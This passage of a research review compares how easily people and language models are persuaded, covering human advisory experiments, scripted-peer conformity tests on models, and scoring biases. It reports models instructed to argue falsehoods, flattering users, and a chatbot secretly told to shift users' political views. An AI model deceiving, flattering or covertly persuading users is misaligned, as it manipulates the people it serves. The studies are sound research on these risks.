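| Always wrong, and the person knew | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, but the person got no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, but the person got no feedback | 48% | 16% |

These persuasion rates are defined in the same way as those for models, and they are high. They depend heavily on whether people could check the adviser's record. When people got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times was no less persuasive than one that had been right four times. Most target models in these experiments can't check the adviser's record either.

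The questions probably make people look easier to persuade than they usually are. The researchers chose puzzles that people find hard, and participants got about half of them right on average, as they would by guessing. Many of the correct answers were therefore intuitions that happened to be right, even when people felt sure of them. Most participants in these three experiments were American psychology students, and the instructions let the model lie.

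In the fourth experiment, people adopted the answer their adviser argued for in 83% of cases when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was a human. Those figures include questions on which the person and the adviser agreed from the start. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation. Liu and colleagues had proposed instead that Claude persuaded people by sounding certain, with words such as "completely" and "totally". But in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger set of conversations, AI used fewer such words than people did and was still more persuasive.

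In Jones and colleagues' four experiments, people were harder to talk out of a correct answer when they were more confident in it. Across the experiments, the researchers estimate that a model could persuade about 82% of people to give up a correct answer if they were 50% confident, and about 60% if they were 90% confident. Among Laustsen and colleagues' models, by contrast, the most consistent were generally the easiest to influence, though consistency across repeated runs isn't the same as feeling confident.

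Reasons also mattered more to people than to models. A conversation changed 42% of people's correct answers and a hint without reasons changed 17%, though an answer given without reasons by a whole group can be more powerful, as Asch's conformity experiments showed. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the explanations in their sarcasm test, one model moved towards its peer only slightly less, and another moved much more.

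Flattery may make people easier to persuade but models harder to persuade. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 flattered people in its first message, the odds that they would later adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't control when the models used flattery. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, flattery made all four models harder to persuade.

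In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 occasionally abandoned a false answer it was meant to defend, as Claude 3 Haiku did over the watched pot, and it rarely persuaded anyone after that. GPT-5 didn't do this in any of its 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that had caused the most trouble. Older experiments may therefore understate how persistently a current model would argue for something false.

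### The same arguments put to people and models

*The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, by Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt to compare the effects on people and models directly. One copy of Llama-2-70B played a climate sceptic, and another wrote a single argument to change its mind. The researchers varied the style of the argument and ran 100 conversations for each version. Arguments that expressed trust or emotional support succeeded more than half the time. Arguments that conveyed status, such as admiration for the listener, came third, and those based on factual knowledge came fourth. Crowdsourcing workers then read pairs of arguments and chose the more convincing one. They also favoured knowledge, trust, support and status, but had a much stronger preference for factual knowledge.

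The experiment compared what persuaded a model with what human workers thought was persuasive. It didn't measure whether the workers changed their own views. They also saw only arguments that had already persuaded the model, so they couldn't have seen one that persuades people but not the model. The model's resistance came from its instructions, and it changed its mind 73% less often when they described it as hard to convince than when they described it as a moderate sceptic. The experiment can therefore compare styles of argument, but can't show whether a model is easier to persuade than a person.

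*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with a symbol. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned the symbol. The researchers then showed eight models each reply separately and asked them, in the role of the poster, whether it had changed their view.

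The usual measure of agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so a model would agree with the posters 50% of the time by chance, however often it answered yes. The models' kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means they matched the posters in about 54% to 59% of cases.

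The low agreement may have causes other than a difference in how models and people respond to arguments. Each label records one person's reaction, and another person with the same opinion might have found the other reply more convincing, so agreement between two people might not be high either. A missing symbol is also weak evidence that a reply failed, since the poster may have been persuaded later in the same exchange. However, the models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments rather than choosing at random.

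Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies that brought in something new worked better with people, while replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post worked better with models. Confident wording helped with people but made no clear difference with models. Credentials and personal experience had more effect on models than on people, and emotion had less. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of the people and 24% of the models, though only about 1% of the replies (roughly 60) were purely emotional.

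The study can't show whether people or models are easier to persuade, because the researchers fixed the human rate at 50% when they paired the replies, and the models' rates varied widely. Based on the errors that Chen and colleagues report, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite said that a reply had changed its view about 80% of the time, and GLM-4.7 about 32%. All eight models said yes less often when the researchers asked them to predict whether the poster would be persuaded, instead of answering as the poster. Gemini's rate fell to about 20%, so it isn't a stable measure of how persuadable the model is.

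Both of these studies assigned the model an opinion to role-play. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known science and technology. In a separate condition, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. The judges, 507 people and several less capable models, answered each question before and after reading the arguments.

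The debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The single adviser may still have influenced people, because if they simply believed whatever it told them, the gains from good advice and the losses from bad advice would cancel out and leave average accuracy near 50%.

The model judges had mixed results. In the version without an assigned opinion, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started at about 85%, so a debate could lower their accuracy much more than raise it. The opposite was true of people. This comparison therefore doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported better results for model judges. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B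 became more accurate with a single adviser who was right and much less accurate with one who was wrong. Hearing both sides made them more robust, especially Qwen. A target that follows any single argument may therefore do better when it also hears an opposing one, but this isn't guaranteed for people or models.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers arrange for the target to read the argument. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other usual features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks, 3,160 American voters used it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the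 ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the yes-or-no vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the full set of questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), respectively.

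Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that a 14-minute conversation about politics is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, but they have some evidence that the effects are real. In their fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not.

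These findings are compatible. One concerns how much a persuasive conversation changes people's views, and the other concerns how often such conversations happen and how persuasive they can be if they have to stay hidden. The 1 pp and 21 pp effects came from different messages as well as different settings. The covert chatbot could bring up basic income at most once in a relevant session, and its remarks on the subject had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The field result is good evidence about secret instructions of this kind, but much weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot for its opinion and then argue with it.

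Laboratory results might seem likely to carry over better for models than for people, because people can ignore a message or never come across it, while an agent has to process whatever is in its input. The field experiment supports the point about people: 40% of those in the covert group never saw a message about basic income, even though the researchers tried to create openings for one.

But missing the message explains only a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap. The researchers estimate that the effect on people who actually received a covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still only about a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. The rest of the gap comes from what happened after people read the message. The 0.068 estimate is uncertain, with a range from zero to 0.136, but even the top of that range is well below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations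 had offered more openings received over twice as many covert arguments but were no more persuaded.

The part about agents is an inference, and it treats reading a message as the same thing as accepting it. In Shih and colleagues' experiment, the false claim was in the model's context every time, but the model seldom followed it when the claim was worded as a rumour. An agent also doesn't read everything that another agent writes. It may open only some search results, or receive a summary that leaves the argument out. A single false sentence inside a long document about something else is a close counterpart to the covert remarks to people. Most of the pairwise experiments don't test that, because they put the argument directly before the question.

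Laboratory results are the strongest evidence about pipelines that closely resemble the test, such as one in which a model reads another model's objection and must immediately decide whether to revise its answer. Models also differ from people in how long a message can affect them. People's new opinions fade over months, whereas a message in a model's context stays there word for word until something removes it. Deleting the conversation removes the message, but if an agent has saved the claim in its notes, the claim can come back in full much later.

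### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would give people and models the same questions and the same messages, word for word. In live conversations, a persuader adapts to its target, so the two groups would read different arguments. Live conversations are more realistic, though, so researchers could add them as a second stage, with the same persuader and instructions for both groups.

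A fair comparison would also have to match the starting points. If a person gets half of the questions right and a model gets 85% right, the model has more correct answers that persuasion could change, as Carro and colleagues' results show. The comparison should include only questions that both answered correctly on their own, and each question should be asked in several forms to exclude lucky guesses. The target's first answer should be its own and not part of a role. People and models should also know the same things about the speaker, including its track record, and either both or neither should be able to look things up.

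Some people and some models will change their answers merely because someone asks again. A control group should therefore answer twice without reading an argument:

effect of the message = (share who switch after reading it) − (share who switch when asked again without it)

The experiment would need to measure this in both directions, to cover receptivity as well as resistance. Asking for a probability as well as an answer would show whether a switch was a small change in probability near the dividing line or a real reversal. Several people should read each message, because it is impossible to tell whether a model's disagreement with them is unusual without knowing how often people agree with each other.

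Even then, the result would apply only to the models tested, because running GPT-5.5 a thousand times doesn't sample other models the way testing a thousand people samples a population. Resistance varied so widely between the models in Huang and colleagues' experiment that whether people were more resistant than models could depend entirely on which models the researchers picked.

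## Experiments with scripted peers who are wrong or right

Researchers can put every target model under the same pressure by writing the peers' messages in advance. Only the target generates its own responses, and the researchers decide how many peers there are, what they assert and whether they are right. They can then vary one of these and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

The method comes from Asch's 1951 experiment, in which groups of students judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the students were actors. On 12 of the 18 trials, the actors all named the same wrong line aloud before the real participant answered. Participants conformed about 32% of the time, while people working alone erred less than 1% of the time. When one actor named the right line, conformity fell to about 5.5%. Three actors were enough for the full effect, according to *A Primer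 on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

*LLMs Trust Their Own* defends scripting peers' answers on the ground that the target model sees only text, so it can't tell a scripted answer from the same answer written by a live model. But scripts don't reproduce how real peers go wrong. Real peers' errors cluster on hard questions and often come with reasons, while a script can make four peers unanimously wrong about an easy question. These experiments therefore measure how models react to a wrong group, not how often they would encounter one.

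### From one wrong peer to four

Hussain and Nielbo ran the before-and-after test on 23 open-weight models from 19 families, released between 2023 and 2026, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each question the second time in a fresh prompt that listed the answers of up to four "other AI assistants", and the model had to reply immediately with a letter or a short phrase. The questions came from two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and GPQA, and from SimpleQA, which has short factual questions without answer options. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one.

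| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, plain statements | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, each with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When the models abandoned a correct answer under pressure from four peers, they switched to the peers' answer in 84% to 89% of cases, even on SimpleQA, where they could have written anything. This means they weren't just confused by the extra text.

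Replacing one of the four wrong peers with a right one lowered conformity by 7.5 pp on MMLU and 16 pp on SimpleQA. This took a supporter away from the wrong answer and also gave one to the right answer. In another condition, the fourth peer gave a different wrong answer, so the group was no longer unanimous but nobody supported the right answer. The models then kept only 1.5 pp more of their correct MMLU answers than they did against a unanimous group, a difference that could be due to chance. Breaking the unanimity therefore did little by itself, and the right peer seems to have helped mainly by naming the right answer.

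*LLMs Trust Their Own* found no such benefit on average. Its twelve models conformed 13.3% of the time with seven wrong peers, and 14.1% with six wrong peers and one right one. Model size may explain why the two studies differ. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less when one peer was right. Five models conformed more, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which would make them smaller than nearly all of Hussain and Nielbo's. The small models mostly gave up the wrong answer only when its supporters were close to losing their majority.

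On every question set, at least 21 of the 23 models were less persuaded by peers who claimed to be certain. In contrast, *Agents Catching Agents* (2026) found that models answering medical questions adopted a confident wrong answer in 42% of cases and a hedged one in 14%. Both results make sense if plain statements are more persuasive than either hedged statements or claims of certainty. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat claims of certainty as suspicious, but they tested only one wording, so the effect could be specific to that phrase.

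The one-line reason had a small effect, probably because it had almost no content. For every question, the reason was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o full arguments written by other copies of GPT-4o that had answered the same question. In 487 of 5,200 cases, it kept its answer when it saw only the other copies' answers but adopted one of those answers when it also saw their reasoning. In 166 of those 487 cases, it gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The rates in the table may therefore be too low for peers who give full arguments.

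### What the models know, and who is speaking

Conformity varied widely between models. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8% of its correct answers, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat gave up 83.7%. Conformity had almost no linear relation to the number of parameters a model uses at each step (a correlation of +0.01). It was more closely related to accuracy. More accurate models tended to conform less (−0.64), and across the 57 subjects in MMLU, average conformity tended to be lower where the models' average accuracy was higher (−0.92). A model that rarely conforms on one kind of question may not be as firm on another, as Yi gave up 63% of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

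Lucky guesses alone could explain the link with accuracy, because they make up more of a weaker model's correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked only at correct answers that a model had kept when faced with one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of those on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, and the link with accuracy remained (−0.62 and −0.40). This filter keeps some guesses and removes some answers that the model knew, so 14.7% is only a rough estimate of how often models abandon something they know.

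The models may not be responding to peers at all. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small models a wrong answer ("The answer is B") six times and varied who appeared to be speaking.

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers given up |
| --- | --- |
| A request to double-check, with no answer named | 10.3% |
| Six statements naming an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
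| Six statements from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six statements with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six statements from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The text alone was enough to produce most of the effect. Some of Asch's participants said afterwards that they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out, but a wish to fit in isn't needed to explain why a model follows an anonymous line in its prompt. Hussain and Nielbo had no condition without a speaker, so it is unclear how much of their 22.8% depends on the presence of peers. Being asked to reconsider can also change a model's answers. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reconsider its answers to questions on which five copies of it had disagreed, it changed 37% of them without seeing any peers' responses. Hussain and Nielbo avoided this problem because their models never saw their first answers and weren't asked to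 reconsider.

Labels affect conformity, even though a speaker isn't necessary for it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority in 16.4% of cases when the majority came from its own group and 4.2% when it came from "Group Green". Calling the peers safety-aligned or safety-audited, without proof, raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave some peers titles such as "team leader". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models became more likely to switch to those peers' answer whether it was right (by about 30 percentage points) or wrong (by 28).

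### The price of standing firm

Hussain and Nielbo also measured receptivity, using four peers who unanimously gave the right answer. The models accepted the correction 59.6% of the time on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA. Resistance fell across the same benchmarks, from 74.9% to 41.1% to 17.8%. This pattern is roughly sensible, since a model with little knowledge of its own has good reason to rely on others.

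The MMLU figures don't fit the title of Qu and colleagues' paper, because right peers corrected far more answers than wrong peers overturned. In their own experiment with four small models, six wrong peers raised the share of correct answers that the models gave up by 47.3 percentage points, while six right peers raised the share of wrong answers corrected by only 18.8 points. Both increases are measured against a mixed group in which three of the six peers gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one, so the baseline already included some corrections caused by right peers.

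The two directions matter most for judging methods meant to reduce conformity. Hussain and Nielbo tested six such methods. Devil's Advocate and Question Distillation come from *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which adapted Asch's design to models. Empowered Persona and Reflection come from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025). Hussain and Nielbo devised the other two. The table gives the MMLU results.

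| Method | What it changes | Resistance | Receptivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Devil's Advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Question Distillation | Tells the model to focus on the question and ignore the peers' framing | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Empowered Persona | Tells the model it is a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
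| Reflection | Tells the model to reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Tells the model to switch only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning-first | Has the model work through the question before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% |

Reflection gained the most resistance, 7.9 pp, but lost 15.3 pp of receptivity. The other methods that required an immediate answer made the same kind of trade. On a graph of resistance against receptivity, those five methods and the condition with no method lie close to a straight line, which Hussain and Nielbo call the resistance–receptivity frontier. For the MMLU figures in the table, the best-fitting line is about:

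resistance = 104 − 0.48 × receptivity

Along this line, receptivity falls by about two points for each extra point of resistance. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in resistance between the six data points on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA.

Six points are too few to establish a limit that no wording can pass, which is what the word "frontier" suggests. A fitted line runs through the middle of its points, so some of them will be above it. Question Distillation is about 2 pp above the MMLU line. It gained 5.1 pp of resistance and lost 5.8 pp of receptivity, a much better rate than Reflection's. The evidence for the trade-off itself is firmer. When Hussain and Nielbo fitted a separate line for each model, it sloped downwards for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two sets.

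Reflection saves 7.9 of every 100 answers when the model is right and its peers are wrong, but loses 15.3 of every 100 corrections when the model is wrong and its peers are right. It therefore helps overall only if the first situation is at least about twice as common as the second. That could be true of a strong model among weak ones, but among equally capable models, four peers who agree are more likely to be right than the one who disagrees.

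### Why an instruction doesn't separate right peers from wrong ones

When peers give an answer without reasons, a wrong answer looks the same as a right one, so the model can only weigh their agreement against its own confidence. Suppose it keeps its own answer when it is at least 60% sure. An instruction to be more independent adds no information about the question, but it might lower that threshold to 50%, so the model also keeps answers it is 50% to 60% sure of. Some of these are right, which raises its resistance to wrong peers, and some are wrong, which lowers its receptivity to right ones.

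Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, states the problem more formally. A change of answer does harm exactly when the first answer was right. Any rule that blocks harmful changes and allows beneficial ones must therefore tell whether the first answer was right. Hu measured how well a model's confidence and other signals available at the time distinguish right first answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the question set.

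These scores also qualify the argument against instructions, because models have some idea of when they are right, and a better prompt could in principle help them use it. Question Distillation may have helped slightly in this way. Training that rewards both resistance and receptivity might do more. But most attempts at better wording have been disappointing. The Anchored Reconsideration prompt describes the right behaviour, yet it raised resistance by only 4.9 pp and lowered receptivity by 10.7 pp. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), telling three models to prioritise the evidence made no significant difference to how often a wrong message overturned their answers, though the samples were small.

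### When the model can work out the answer

Unlike the other methods, reasoning-first has the model try to solve the problem itself. Suppose the question is 17 × 6 and the peers all answer 112. A model that does the multiplication gets 102 and has a reason to reject their answer. If its own first answer was 112 and the peers answer 102, the same calculation gives it a reason to accept theirs. Thinking for longer doesn't provide this check when the model can't work out the answer, as with the year of a little-known treaty.

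Across all of MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo found small gains from reasoning in both directions, neither clearly different from zero. The result was clearer when they divided the 57 subjects into 20 in which a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, and 37 that depend mostly on recall, such as history and law.

| Subjects | Measure | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
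| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivable | Resistance | 70.7% | 77.9% |
| Derivable | Receptivity | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Recall | Resistance | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Recall | Receptivity | 57.9% | 56.7% |

On the derivable subjects, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 pp and receptivity by 9.6 pp. No other method raised both. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the instructions did. GPQA answers can be derived, unlike SimpleQA answers, but these models averaged only 36.9% on GPQA, and Hussain and Nielbo argue that a derivation has to be correct to help. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on the models' average accuracy rather than an inspection of what the models wrote.

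Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into derivable and recall after seeing that reasoning helped on MMLU but not on the other sets, which makes it easier to find a division that suits the result. Someone who had only the written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and the difference between the two kinds of subject appeared in each half of the list. These are reasonable checks on how they applied the rule, but both use the same questions and models as the original finding. The gain in receptivity is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 percentage points.

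The gains could also come from the models solving more problems themselves rather than judging their peers better. The receptivity test used questions that the models got wrong when they had to answer immediately. With time to reason, they would have got some of these right without any peers, and the test would still count those answers as accepted corrections. Hussain and Nielbo didn't test reasoning without peers, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes, though the difference may not matter to someone who only wants correct answers.

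This could also explain why Qu and colleagues got a different result. Their models reasoned step by step both before and after seeing the peers' answers. Reasoning cut the share of correct answers overturned by a wrong group from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction. If a model has already reasoned about a question and got it wrong, a second attempt is less likely to succeed. The earlier reasoning also stayed in the conversation, where it could serve as an argument for the wrong answer. So it probably matters whether a model starts reasoning before or after it sees the peers' answers.

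The main figures come from models that answered immediately, so they may not fully apply to current systems, which often reason by default. One of the 23 models, gpt-oss-20b, always reasons before it answers. Its conformity was only 5.1% on MMLU but 57.6% on SimpleQA, which fits the idea that reasoning protects a model when the answer can be worked out. But this is only one model, and Yi did better on MMLU without reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo also used a single prompt for each condition and tested no model above 70 billion parameters. All the frontier models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed too, but hardly at all to answers far from their own, and ten peers often had no more effect than five. Stronger models may therefore resist absurd claims but still follow a group to an answer they already found plausible.

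### Checks from outside the group

*LLMs Trust Their Own* recommends that every agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, and that the system combine those first answers. Agreement is then more informative, because four agents that reached the same answer separately provide more evidence than one agent and three that copied it. This protects only the first round, and the same pressure returns once the agents read each other's answers and revise their own, as they do in live debate.

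A check from outside the group should help more. Hussain and Nielbo predict that a search engine or a tool, such as a calculator or a program that runs code, would raise both resistance and receptivity even where reasoning fails, because the model wouldn't have to complete the derivation itself. They didn't test this, and neither did Hu, who expected the same result in a paper a month later. The logic is sound, but a search can return the same false claim the peers are making, and the agent first has to decide to run the check.

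*The Troy Moment* (2026) describes groups of agents that used tools to work on software problems and shared a message board. After one agent posted a diagnosis, the others typically looked at the relevant code or test themselves before they endorsed it or changed course. This is encouraging, but none of the posts was a planted falsehood, so the runs don't show how many false claims such checking would catch.

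## Whether strong persuaders are also hard to persuade

Some papers describe a trade-off between persuading others and resisting persuasion. The phrase can refer to three different claims:

- Models that persuade well tend to be easy to persuade.
- A change that improves one of these abilities in a given model, such as turning on its reasoning mode, makes the other worse.
- Training a model to persuade makes it easier to persuade.

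Any of these could be true without the others. If the most persuasive models were also the easiest to persuade, that might only reflect how their developers trained them, and making one of them more persuasive might not affect its resistance. Comparisons between models provide little evidence of a trade-off between persuasiveness and resistance. Turning on a model's reasoning mostly seems to help it resist persuasion, with no consistent effect on how persuasive it is. The effect of training is an open question.

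### A ranking of nine models

The master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) makes the most direct claim that good persuaders are easy to persuade. Nine small open-weight models played 18 invented characters, such as a metalworker in Germany and a fisherman in Ghana. One model wrote an argument about a propaganda statement, and another answered five differently worded questions about whether the statement was true, both before and after reading the argument. The score was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

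| Model | Rank as persuader | Rank in resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9 | 7 |

Roy sees a "clear and consistent inverse relationship" between how persuasive a model is and how well it resists persuasion. Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini were among the best persuaders and were the easiest to persuade, while the DeepSeek model was very hard to persuade and was a middling persuader. Roy suggests that a flexible model is good at both making and absorbing arguments.

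The full ranking gives this idea little support. Llama-3.1-8B came second as a persuader and third in resistance, and Qwen1.5-7B did badly at both. The rank correlation between persuasion and resistance is only −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Without Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini, it would be +0.43.

With so few models, a correlation of this size is easy to get by chance. If the two abilities were unrelated, the standard error of a rank correlation over n models would be about:

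standard error = 1 / √(n − 1)

For Roy's nine models, the standard error of the correlation is 0.35, so only a correlation beyond about ±0.7 would be surprising if the true correlation were zero. For the fifteen models that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, the standard error is still 0.27. A study would need nearly 50 reasonably independent models to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.4, and four of Roy's nine are different sizes of the same model.

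The score is also flawed because it records how far a target's answers moved but not in which direction, so a target that reacted against an argument would count as persuaded. In other experiments, by Laustsen and colleagues, such backfire occurred in 7% to 15% of exchanges on average, depending on the task. Roy's persuaders could also choose whether to support or oppose the statement, so a persuader that argued for what the target already believed might not have been able to change its answers much.

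The models differed less as persuaders than as targets. Mistral-Nemo's average score as a persuader was only about 26% higher than that of the weakest Qwen model, while Phi-3-mini moved about six times as far as the DeepSeek model when they were targets. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), eight models that discussed moral dilemmas also differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded. But Llama-3.1-8B, which was among the most resistant models in Roy's study, was one of the two easiest to persuade in this one when the right choice was unclear. If a model's resistance depends this much on the task, a relation between resistance and persuasiveness on one task may not hold on another.

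### Models that do both well

Some, but not all, persuasive models are also hard to persuade. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Bozdag and colleagues report that o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, was an effective persuader and hard to persuade. Among the models Laustsen and colleagues studied, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-27B were both persuasive, but gpt-oss-20b was relatively stable and Gemma-27B was the easiest to influence.

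*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested newer models by having one model play a user and try to change an assistant's opinion. Claude Opus succeeded against Mistral Large 3 in 94% of cases, while the smaller Claude Haiku succeeded in 61%. As targets, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both hard to persuade, and each of the three persuaders in the study changed their positions in at most 27% of cases. Opus was thus a better persuader than Haiku without being noticeably easier to persuade. However, because the persuader played a user, some targets may have given way out of sycophancy.

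Some tests may understate the differences between persuaders. In the same study, the strongest and weakest persuaders differed by only 6.3 percentage points when the assistant had no opinion to defend. A comparison that uses only neutral targets could therefore make all the persuaders look about equally good and miss a relation between persuasiveness and resistance.

A handful of such models is enough to show that a model can be both persuasive and hard to persuade, so any trade-off between the two isn't strict. But so few models can't establish how the two abilities are related in general.

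Two features of these experiments could also create a relation between how persuasive a model is and how easily it is persuaded, for reasons unrelated to skill at arguing. One is that training a model to avoid falsehoods could make it reluctant both to accept a false claim and to argue for one, so a resistant model would look like a weak persuader. Dementaviciute and colleagues found evidence of this reluctance in a test where models had to write paragraphs supporting false claims. Depending on the model, they declined in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs, either openly or by correcting the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false claim, it persuaded the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

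Live conversation can have the opposite effect, because a persuader that is easy to persuade may abandon its own case, as Claude 3 Haiku did over the watched pot. Resistance therefore helps a model persuade in conversation. A persuader that writes a single message and never sees a reply can't be talked out of its case, so a study should report the relation between persuasiveness and resistance separately for the two formats.

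### How a round-robin can distort the relation

In a round-robin, every model tries to persuade every other model, and each model's persuasion score is its average success. If models don't also argue with copies of themselves, this average is biased against models that are easy to persuade.

Suppose three models are equally persuasive, but model A gives up its answer 80% of the time, while B and C give up theirs 20% of the time.

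| Persuader | Success against A | Success against B | Success against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | not tested | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | not tested | 20% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 20% | not tested | 50% |

A looks much less persuasive than the others only because it never argues with itself, the easiest model to persuade. The results would make it seem that good persuaders are also hard to persuade, even though all three models persuade equally well. If each model also argued with itself, all three would score 40%.

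In general, if n models are equally persuasive, the gap between two of their scores is:

gap in persuasion scores = (difference in how often they give way) / (n − 1)

The model that gives way more often gets the lower score. In the example, a difference of 60 pp in how often A and B give way creates a gap of 30 pp between their scores. With ten models the gap would be 6.7 pp, which could still matter because real differences between persuaders are often small. The distortion always makes persuasiveness and resistance seem to go together, so it could hide a real trade-off. It doesn't explain Roy's result, which points the other way and comes from a grid that includes self-play.

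Self-play removes this distortion but can introduce another, because models may treat copies of themselves differently from other models. In Laustsen and colleagues' experiments, other models influenced gpt-oss-20b 17% to 79% less than its own copies did, depending on the task. Other models influenced Llama-70B 13% to 27% more than its own copies did. A fairer design would test every persuader on the same separate group of targets, and every target against the same separate group of persuaders. Dementaviciute and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the target whenever a test needed a fixed one. This makes the persuaders comparable but does not measure their own resistance to persuasion.

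Self-play alone can't show whether strong persuaders are also hard to persuade. In some of Ju and colleagues' experiments, each model argued with a copy of itself, and they defined the listener's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate. If a model persuades its copy 40% of the time, it scores 40% for persuasion and 60% for resistance. With only these experiments, a model with a higher persuasion score would always have a lower resistance score, by definition.

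### Turning on a model's reasoning

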